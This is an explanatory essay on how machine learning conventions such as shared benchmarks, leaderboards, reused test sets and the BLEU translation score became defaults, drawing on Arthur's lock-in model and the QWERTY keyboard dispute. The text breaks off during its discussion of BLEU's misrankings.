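# How engineering shortcuts became standard practice in machine learning

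## What counts as a shortcut, and how a choice becomes a default

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine translation, image recognition and chatbots all use it. People who build these programs share many working habits. They measure progress on the same public test sets, and for many years they scored translations with a formula called BLEU. They train language programs to predict the next word, split rare words into pieces and scrape their text from the web. They adjust the program with a method called Adam, often copying its settings from the paper that introduced it, and then refine the program by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

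Some of these habits survive because they work better than the alternatives, and some had vocal critics from the start. The easy explanation, that someone needed a quick fix, meant to replace it and never did, may therefore be false for any given habit.

### The parts of a language model

Suppose a ferry company wants a program that answers passengers' emails. The program uses a *model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*, that turns text into a prediction. The text the model learns from is its *training data*. The model processes and produces text as *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words, so "timetable" might be split into "time" and "table".

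A language model is trained to predict the next token in existing text. If an e-mail in the training data contains "The last ferry leaves at nine", the software feeds in "The last ferry leaves at", and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *loss* measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training tries to make it small. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true token. It is 2.30 if "nine" got a probability of 0.1, 0.69 if it got 0.5, and zero if it got 1. The *gradient* lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The software moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text, many thousands of times.

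A ferry company that wants a model to answer passengers' questions does not have enough e-mail to teach it English, so its engineers train the model in stages. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, uses general text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on narrower data, such as a few thousand old exchanges between staff and passengers, to fit the model to a task or a style of behaviour. To compare the model with a competitor's, the engineers need a *benchmark*, which is a fixed task, dataset and score. Theirs might be 500 passenger questions with agreed answers, scored by the percentage that each system gets right.

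Very little of this follows from mathematics. Somebody chose the loss, the step size, the way of splitting words, the text and the 500 questions. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort such choices by what the developer knew when making them. An intentional choice rests on an understanding of its effect, as when the engineers pick a simpler model so that staff can see why it gave an answer. A conventional choice is made out of convenience, fashion or a lack of alternatives, without knowledge of its effect. An example would be copying the step size of a popular model without checking that it suits ferry e-mails. An arbitrary choice has no predictable relation to the finished model. The standard example is the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Developers discover its effect only by training several models and comparing them.

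Ganesh and colleagues add that few real choices, if any, belong wholly to one category. They also don't consider a developer's use of the only available pretrained model intentional, even if the developer knows exactly what that model will do. They worry that convention makes systems from different developers behave alike, so the same fault appears everywhere at once.

That scheme describes a developer at one moment, so following a choice over decades takes three more terms. A *stopgap* is a choice that people make mainly because it is cheap or available, while expecting or wanting something better. A *default* is a choice that people make without giving reasons, so that only departures from it need defending. *Lock-in* is the state in which switching costs keep a choice in place whether or not it is the best one. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online notebook entry, gives economists'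 more precise version of lock-in, in which staying with the old technology is an equilibrium (nobody gains by changing course alone) unless the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. A stopgap may never become a default, and many defaults began as carefully argued proposals. A default also need not be locked in, since an engineer who could replace it by editing one line may keep it simply because it works.

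### Arthur's model of adoption

Lock-in can happen without anyone making a mistake. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) with a small model in which a technology improves as more people adopt it.

Two technologies, A and B, compete. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Half of them start out valuing A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half start with the reverse. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone, because users find faults, write manuals and teach newcomers.

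At first, people follow their tastes. If A has seven adopters and B has four, someone who prefers B values A at 6 + 7 = 13 and B at 10 + 4 = 14, so they choose B. If A has nine adopters and B still has four, the same person values A at 15 and B at 14, so they choose A. People who prefer A choose it too, so once A leads by five, everyone chooses it and its lead keeps growing. (At a lead of exactly four, A and B are worth the same to someone who prefers B, and we assume they choose B.) The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

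Until one technology is five adopters ahead, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The lead is certain to reach plus five or minus five eventually. From a level start, this takes 25 arrivals on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. An observer who knew everyone's tastes exactly could therefore predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. A head start of two adopters raises A's chance from 50 to 70 per cent, even in a market that may later grow to millions.

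In this example the winner is no worse than the loser would have been. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, explains how a worse technology can also win. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and A is worth 10 at first and B is worth 6, but A gains 1 with each adopter while B would gain 2. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. With 100 adopters, A is worth 110. B would have been worth 206 with the same 100 adopters, but because nobody uses it, it is worth only 6 to a newcomer. It would take a subsidy of more than 104 to make that one newcomer choose B, which is why Arthur thought that small taxes and subsidies achieve nothing once a lead is established.

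The model simplifies by assuming that adopters cannot wait and do not look ahead, and that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to gain an early lead. Its result also depends on returns that keep rising. Arthur notes that if the benefits of experience run out, the two technologies can go on sharing the market. If each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next, as when hydroelectric power uses up the good dam sites, each technology ends up with about half the market and early accidents have no lasting effect.

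He also thought that the most common real case was one he had not modelled. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and by the time those conditions change, they have adapted their work and equipment to it. One of his examples was FORTRAN, a programming language of the 1950s. Researchers have proposed further causes peculiar to machine learning, such as specialised hardware and career incentives, but the same process can happen without them.

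### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of how a choice becomes a default is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error because the metal bars that carried the letters kept jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competing typewriters without these bars were appearing.

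Touch typing decided the competition between keyboard layouts in favor of QWERTY, Remington's layout. The technique arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had, and offices wanted the keyboard that most typists knew. David names three factors: typists' skills had to match the machine, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and a typist could not easily unlearn one. Manufacturers could change layouts at little cost, so they adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

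David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he said that users of a rival layout, which August Dvorak designed in the 1930s, held most of the speed records. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's design. Their 1996 article for Reason, *Typing Errors*, criticizes the Navy study, which retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and gave 18 others more practice on QWERTY. The study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed,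 and the change to the starting speed alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, then a naval officer and the owner of the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself. In a more careful 1956 study for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. When they then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, the QWERTY typists improved faster.

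That disposes of the ten-day claim, but it does not show that the two layouts are equally good. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis read those figures as no clear advantage, but Kay replies that an advantage of that size would normally win a market if nothing stood in the way. The safest statement is that nobody has shown QWERTY to be inferior by enough to make switching worthwhile for a trained typist, though the answer could be different for a beginner.

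Later work also undermines the idea that the layout was an accident. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports how often letters whose typebars hung side by side in the early machine appear next to each other in the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. This happens 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was never a stopgap, because it was close to the best available layout for the machine of the 1870s. It is still used on keyboards that have no typebars to jam. The case is good evidence that a choice can outlive its reason, but it only weakly supports the claim that a market can get stuck with something much worse.

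### Four questions, and what can answer them

"Shortcut" and "lock-in" bundle together several claims that can be true or false separately, in machine learning as much as in typing. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Did the people who made the choice call it provisional?
2. What alternatives existed at the time?
3. Why did the alternatives lose? They may have been worse, or dearer, or nobody may have compared them fairly.
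4. Has anyone challenged or replaced the choice since?

There is no clear sign in the surviving letters that Sholes and his backer James Densmore thought the QWERTY layout temporary, though in 1877 they were still discussing extra rows and keys. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters had an alternative, the "Ideal" layout, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, was enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words. According to David, it lost because typists already knew QWERTY. Speed contests of the period did little to show which layout was faster, since typists on non-QWERTY machines also set records. Newer layouts have appeared since, including Colemak in 2006, but few people use them even though software can now change a keyboard's layout for free.

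The sources behind such answers differ in what they can prove. Statements from the time, when they exist, are the best guide to what people intended. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 letters, patent applications and business papers of the typewriter's inventors and found only a few minor remarks on the layout. In one, from November 1872, Densmore wrote that the change of keyboard "makes but little or no difference". Galbraith and Kay attribute the lack of discussion to trade secrecy, but the partners might have written just as little if they had bigger problems. A machine learning paper that gives no reason for a setting is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers may have had a reason but no room to print it.

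Recollections fill some of these gaps but can be unreliable. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found that practitioners' own histories give too much attention to the author's role and rely on anecdote. A researcher whose stopgap became standard may well remember it as foresight. They also warn that historians of such a recent subject cannot see records that companies keep closed.

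Citation counts measure how far an idea has spread, but not why it spread or whether the people citing it checked anything. Kay found 4,206 citations of David's article by 2011. Liebowitz and Margolis, writing in Reason, looked at the 28 from 1994 and judged that the great majority repeated the story uncritically. They also had trouble finding the Navy study on which much of the story rested. After failing to get it from the Library of Congress and the National Archives, they found a copy at an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

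Controlled comparisons come closest to showing which option is better, provided that both sides get the same treatment, which they did not in the Navy study. Even a careful test has a limited scope. The government's typists already knew QWERTY, so their results are little evidence of which layout a beginner should learn. In Arthur's example with 100 adopters, a careful test would correctly show that A is far better, at 110 to B's 6, but not that B would have reached 206 if it had been used as much. A default in machine learning has often had years of tuning and software built around it. When a new rival loses to it, the cause may be the rival's design or the work it has not yet had, and only a test that gives the rival comparable effort can show which.

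## Shared test sets and leaderboards

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each tested its method on characters it had collected itself, so nobody could say whose method was best. The shared test set began as an easy way to compare methods.

### Highleyman's punched cards

Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, built a scanner that turned handwriting into punched cards. Fifty people each wrote out the 26 letters and ten digits, which made 1,800 characters. Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to send the data to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and added that a formal standard should be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine" (quoted in Orr and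 Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*).

The shared characters were still useful. Bledsoe and Browning reported that their method recognised 78.4 per cent of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method and ran it on the shared characters, it recognised 19.6 per cent, where guessing would get 2.8 per cent. The first figure may have been honest, since a method can do well on neat writing and badly on untidy writing, but other laboratories could learn little from it.

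Bledsoe then tried the method on the shared data himself, training the program on characters from 40 of the writers and testing it on 360 characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented train/test split, the division of a dataset into examples for learning and examples for scoring. Without a split, a program that only memorises its examples looks perfect.

### Pierce's letter and DARPA's contests

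John Pierce, a senior Bell Labs executive, thought most speech recognition research was worthless, and he had the influence to threaten it. In 1966 a committee he chaired persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. His more serious complaint was that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers learned nothing anyone could build on when their elaborate systems failed for obscure reasons.

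Pierce wanted basic science to come first. According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Pierce's letter left most American companies and universities working on very small problems or avoiding the field. Jelinek's group at IBM carried on, and from 1972 it compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a score that a computer could calculate.

In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, turned this working habit into a contest between laboratories. Accounts differ on who began it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit the programme manager Allen Sears with proposing it in 1985 and Charles Wayne with organising the first competition in 1987. Liberman, like Orr and Kang, names Wayne, who started a speech programme at DARPA in 1986, but also traces part of the idea to Jelinek's efforts to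 share the cost of expensive data. The accounts are compatible if Sears proposed the contest and Wayne made it work, but they rest largely on participants' memories.

In the *common task method*, research teams compete on shared data and are scored automatically by a measure the organisers set in advance. In DARPA's speech contests, the teams' programs transcribed recordings that the teams had not seen. The team with the most words right won the grant, and all the teams had to disclose their methods. Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant testing took them back to kindergarten, but they took part because money was scarce.

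The 1987 contest had two entrants. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the hidden Markov model won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's model, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The scoring was crude, since it counted a wrong "the" as heavily as a wrong "not", but the results settled the dispute after argument had failed to.

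DARPA designed its contests deliberately, imposed them over researchers' objections and paid for fresh test data. The shortcut was to keep using the same test data afterwards. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began giving away a collection of datasets online. Researchers adopted it because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Collecting new examples for every new model would have cost far more. Machine translation researchers later got an inexpensive automatic score, BLEU, as well.

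### The Netflix Prize, ImageNet and GLUE

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, made the format famous. In October 2006 it offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own. It released about 100 million ratings and withheld about three million more. Half of the withheld ratings were used to score programs on a public leaderboard, and the other half decided the winner, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the leaderboard. Orr and Kang report that about 40,000 teams formed. Only 5,169 of them submitted anything, according to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the uses and harms of machine learning data.

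The contest drew attention to matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations by 1998, but only the Netflix leaderboard showed that it beat the usual method of finding customers with similar tastes. Netflix never used the winning entry, a combination of 104 algorithms, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By the time a team reached the target in 2009, Netflix was also streaming films, and records of what people watched were more useful to it than their star ratings.

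In the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The photographs came from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and about 49,000 online workers had labelled the database behind the contest. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but its makers could train a much larger version by using graphics cards. Neural network research then grew rapidly, and other kinds of model became less popular.

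GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) brought the shared test set and leaderboard to language models. It combines a model's results on several English-language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence paraphrases another, into a single score. Researchers soon treated that score as a measure of overall progress in language understanding.

### What the single score displaced

Before benchmark tables became the norm, many papers included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose a ferry company has 1,000 old e-mails with which to train a system to answer passengers' questions. Method A gets 90 per cent of the questions right after 1,000 examples and 92 per cent after 100,000, while method B gets 60 per cent right after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 100,000. The company should choose A, but it would need the learning curve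 to see this, because a benchmark table based on the full dataset would list only the results after 100,000 examples and rank B first.

Theoretical guarantees also became less important. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning deals with how many examples and how much computing a method needs to keep its error below a chosen limit with high probability. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory connects a model's accuracy on new data with its simplicity. Reviewers also used to judge papers on several qualities. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers with theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments.

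Koch and Peterson describe how papers gradually came to need a record score to be published at the main conferences, though a record score was never enough by itself. Their chronology shows that contests alone did not cause the change. Learning curves, guarantees and review on many criteria were widely used alongside benchmarks through the 1990s and 2000s, when several kinds of model were about equally accurate and researchers had to argue for theirs on other grounds. After 2012, larger neural networks kept winning on accuracy, and the other grounds counted for less. The evidence, 45 interviews and counts of papers by topic, is consistent with this account but cannot separate the effect of benchmarks from that of cheap graphics cards.

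### A few datasets, often borrowed

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far research had concentrated on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that groups papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all of the task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median across tasks in 2020 was 0.60, which is the coefficient for a task with five datasets if researchers use one of them 17 times and the other four twice each. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015, with a weaker trend in language research.

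Researchers often used datasets made for other tasks, 57.8 per cent of the time in the median task. The median was 71.9 per cent in computer vision and 27.4 per cent in language research. Only 7.5 per cent of papers on image generation evaluated programs on data made for that task. New datasets kept appearing, but researchers used them less. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses in the catalogue.

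Koch and colleagues caution that a community has to concentrate on a benchmark to some extent before it can learn whether it is any good, and that some data, such as medical records, is available to only a few institutions. Volunteers supplied much of the catalogue, and its division into tasks is partly subjective. The figures show that researchers reuse and borrow datasets heavily, but not how often a borrowed dataset is a poor fit for its new purpose.

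Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), argue that the most prestigious benchmarks are in principle a poor fit for the general abilities they are supposed to measure. They compare ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title, where the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. ImageNet's creators spoke of mapping "the entire world of objects", but its categories were not based on a theory of vision, and only three of the 1,000 used in its contest were kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Raji and colleagues suggest that GLUE's tasks were also chosen because they were readily available.

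Their concern is *construct validity*, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. DARPA's early contests largely avoided this problem because they tested the job users wanted done, which was transcribing speech correctly. No finite set of questions can test "language understanding" as directly. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful but object to the general claims people base on them. A program can therefore legitimately rank first on GLUE without understanding language better than the program in second place.

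### Why a reused test set should mislead

Even if a benchmark measured exactly the right thing, scores on a finite test set would still depend partly on luck, so anyone who keeps choosing the highest score is partly choosing luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

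Statistics can say how large the error may be. Suppose researchers test k models on n examples drawn at random, having fixed all k models before they see any result. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a test accuracy more than ε away from the true accuracy is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding up this chance over all k models gives at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). If we want the total to be no more than δ, we can solve for ε:

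ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With δ set to 0.05, the guarantee holds with 95 per cent probability. For a test set of 10,000 images and one model, ε is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. It rises to 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. Testing many models does little harm in itself, because ε depends on k only through its logarithm.

The guarantee weakens when researchers look at one result before designing the next model, as they nearly always do. The formula then has to cover every model they might have built in response to earlier results. If each result leads to one of two next models, 1,000 rounds of testing allow for nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models, and ε rises to about 19 points. That is too loose for comparing models that differ by one point.

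Reusing a test set can produce a misleading score. Suppose that the ferry company's 500 test questions all have yes-or-no answers, and that an engineer submits 1,000 programs that answer by tossing a coin. Nearly half of them will score above 50 per cent by luck. If she combines those by majority vote, the resulting program will get about 79 per cent of the 500 questions right, but only 50 per cent of new questions.

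Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook already warned against "training on the testing data", and a 2017 edition of another standard text still advised readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. But researchers published their test sets for anyone to download, and they have evaluated models on the popular ones tens of thousands of times.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had made the scores unreliable. They built new test sets, as similar to the originals as possible, for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took Flickr pictures from the same period as the originals and had online workers check the labels under nearly the original instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the 10,000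 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than chance could explain. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83 to 72 per cent. But the order of the models hardly changed. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet images ranked third on the new ones, the one that had ranked fourth moved up to first, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both.

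Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If researchers had merely been adapting their models to the old pictures, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new pictures.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder pictures. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels, and varied only how often workers had matched each picture to its category. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test for the pictures workers had matched most often, and 12 points lower for the version whose match rate was closest to the original's. The experiment cannot rule out that reusing the original test inflated every model's score by the same amount, since that would not change the models'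 ranking or the gains between them.

This sensitivity to the choice of pictures is also the best argument for sharing a test set. If each laboratory followed the same published procedure but collected its own pictures, as scientists in many other fields would, differences between the collections could easily outweigh differences between the models. *Datasets* draws this conclusion, which makes Highleyman's stopgap look more reasonable, because a fixed and imperfect sample may rank methods more reliably than several new, carefully collected ones.

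Hardt and the computer scientist Avrim Blum have suggested that reuse did so little harm because publication customs protect the test set. Researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous record. Blum and Hardt turned this custom into an algorithm called the Ladder, which announces a new score only when it beats the best so far by some margin and otherwise repeats the old record. They proved that the Ladder keeps the leading score accurate, since most attempts reveal nothing a researcher could adapt to. However, researchers with a public test set see all their own scores, including the unpublished ones, which weakens this explanation. Recht and colleagues suggest instead that the models people train may be too similar to fit a test set's quirks in many different ways. Their data gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

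Hardt has since gone further, calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that they were never good at measuring a model's accuracy but that they rank models well. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how his group tested this. They built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differed from it as much as possible, using images from a noisy web crawl that no person had checked. When they trained the well-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that rankings are stable in image recognition, but they may be less stable in other fields.

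### Why language models are harder to rank

ImageNet contestants all trained their models on the same pictures, but developers of language models use huge collections of web text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This problem is called *contamination*. Orr and Kang give the example of a dataset, commonly used to train language models, that contained test examples from GLUE. Google's Gemini team has acknowledged that contamination may have affected its own results.

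Model rankings survived the reuse of ImageNet, but contamination threatens them. If one model has seen more of the test material than another, it may rank higher while being worse at everything else. Hardt compares it to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. He proposes fine-tuning each model on the same material for the task before testing it. He does not estimate how far contamination distorts current rankings, and outsiders who cannot inspect a company's training data would struggle to do so.

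Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different kind of instability. For example, if model A beats model B on three of five tasks, A leads on average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. If a weak model C is then added, and it comes last on those three tasks but ranks between B and A on the other two, A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular benchmarks in this way, and that benchmarks with more varied tasks are more sensitive to it.

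Benchmarks also become *saturated* faster, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer separate them. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports that most leading benchmarks were saturated by mid-2026. It cites a study of sixty language-model benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues that found saturation to be the norm. The usual response is to write a harder test, but that is difficult once models outperform the people who would write and mark it. Using models as judges does not solve the problem, because they favour their own answers. Hardt's essay adds that when the judge is no better than the model under test, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Some leaderboards avoid answer keys altogether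 and rank models by users' votes.

### The argument for judging research in several ways

Lotfi and colleagues object to the near-monopoly of benchmarking, though they do not think benchmarking was a mistake. Their central idea is *exaptation*, a term from biology for when a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes decisive for another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. They argue that research ideas do this too, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look useless, and that a field that rewards little besides benchmark scores will abandon more of them too early.

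Part of the explanation is that, as in Arthur's model, a new method has to compete with one that has already had years of work. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of neural machine translation, which researchers had tried by 1997 but which became competitive only around 2014, when the necessary computing power, data and training methods were available. Another of their examples is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and a second to detect the fakes. "Generative Adversarial Nets" did not claim better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference. It later became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

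They expect the problem to get worse as researchers turn to studying whether AI systems are safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. Whether a photograph shows a bird is a matter of fact, but people still disagree about what "aligned" means, so a benchmark for it may make one definition standard before anyone has found a good one.

They propose that conferences score papers under several schemes, such as one that rewards novelty and another that rewards benchmark results, and accept the best papers under each. Reviewers could choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and funders could protect work that cannot yet compete on scores.

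The great success of benchmark-driven research is the main argument in its favor. Lotfi and colleagues argue in response that the contests used ideas, above all neural networks, that a few stubborn people had kept working on through decades of neglect. They acknowledge a harder objection, that nobody can observe the discoveries a different system would have produced. They compare this to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove important. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they concede that computing costs and industry influence may be responsible too.

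Their historical cases are better evidence of delay than of permanent loss, because every idea they name survived. Some of the history also counts against their argument. Hidden Markov models were unfashionable in 1987, as neural networks were before 2012, and in both cases results on a shared test set forced sceptics to take the method seriously.

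## BLEU, the automatic stand-in for human judges of translation

Translation researchers depended on people to grade the output of their systems, because a sentence has many correct translations. A computer can score a speech recognition contest by counting the wrong words, since each recording has only one correct transcript. In 2002, four researchers at IBM proposed BLEU, a formula to stand in for the human graders of translation.

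*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed an automatic score to avoid the cost and delay of human evaluation. A human evaluation could take months and had to be repeated for each new version of a program, so developers who changed their programs every day had no quick way to tell good ideas from bad. The name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy", and the paper offers the score as a substitute for skilled judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations. The paper does not call the score temporary or say what should replace it.

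### How the score works

BLEU compares a program's translation with one or more human translations, called *references*. It compares their *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words. *Precision* is the share of n-grams in the program's translation that also occur in a reference.

Simple precision can give a nonsensical translation a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues imagined a program that outputs "the the the the the the the" when the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words occur in a reference, so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, so that each word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the clipped precision is 2/7. For pairs of words it is zero, because "the the" occurs in neither reference.

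The full score uses n-grams of one to four words. For each length, the software adds up the clipped matches over the whole test set and divides by the number of n-grams in the program's output, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. BLEU is their geometric mean multiplied by a *brevity penalty*, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the program's output, and r is the length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to the output for each sentence. Papineni and colleagues chose a geometric mean because precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average would give too much weight to single words.

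*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example from a 2005 contest. A program translated a sentence about a prisoner as "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." If punctuation marks count as words, 15 of the translation's 18 words match at least one of the four reference translations, as do 10 of its 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.42. The reference closest in length also has 18 words, so there is no penalty for brevity, and researchers would usually report the score as 42 points.

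The brevity penalty lowers the score of a program that outputs only a short fragment likely to match. If the output had been only "to Miami, Florida.", every n-gram would have matched and all four precisions would have been 1. But the output would have had five words and the reference 18, making BP e^(1 − 18/5), or 0.07, and the score 7 points.

To test BLEU, Papineni and colleagues used five English translations of about 500 Chinese sentences from news stories. Three came from commercial programs and two from people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated a sample of 250 translated sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with their ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Both figures rest on only five points, one for each translation.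 The two human translations had BLEU scores more than twice as high as any program's, so much of the agreement may only show that BLEU could separate human translations from those of the programs of the day.

### Scrambled sentences and misranked programs

BLEU measures word order only within matching n-grams. Cutting a sentence between neighbouring words that match no pair in a reference, then shuffling the pieces, does not lower its score. The sentence about the prisoner falls into eight pieces, which have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. One begins "which will he was, when taken". Replacing the unmatched words "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" does not change the score either. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that some sentences from one of the best-scoring programs of 2005 had more than 10⁷³ equivalent orders.

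Real programs do not shuffle their output at random, so this only proves that translations of very different quality can get the same score. Callison-Burch and colleagues also give two cases in which BLEU gave real translations misleading scores. In a 2005 contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first of seven, while BLEU ranked it sixth. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine-translated phrases and edited the result. Among the other six entries, BLEU scores accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations kept. With the edited entry included, they accounted for 14 per cent.

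The other case involved no human editing. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical programs that had learned from European Parliament proceedings. They trained one on the full 14 to 15 million words in each language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that. They chose the smaller amount so that the second program would score just above Systran on BLEU. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

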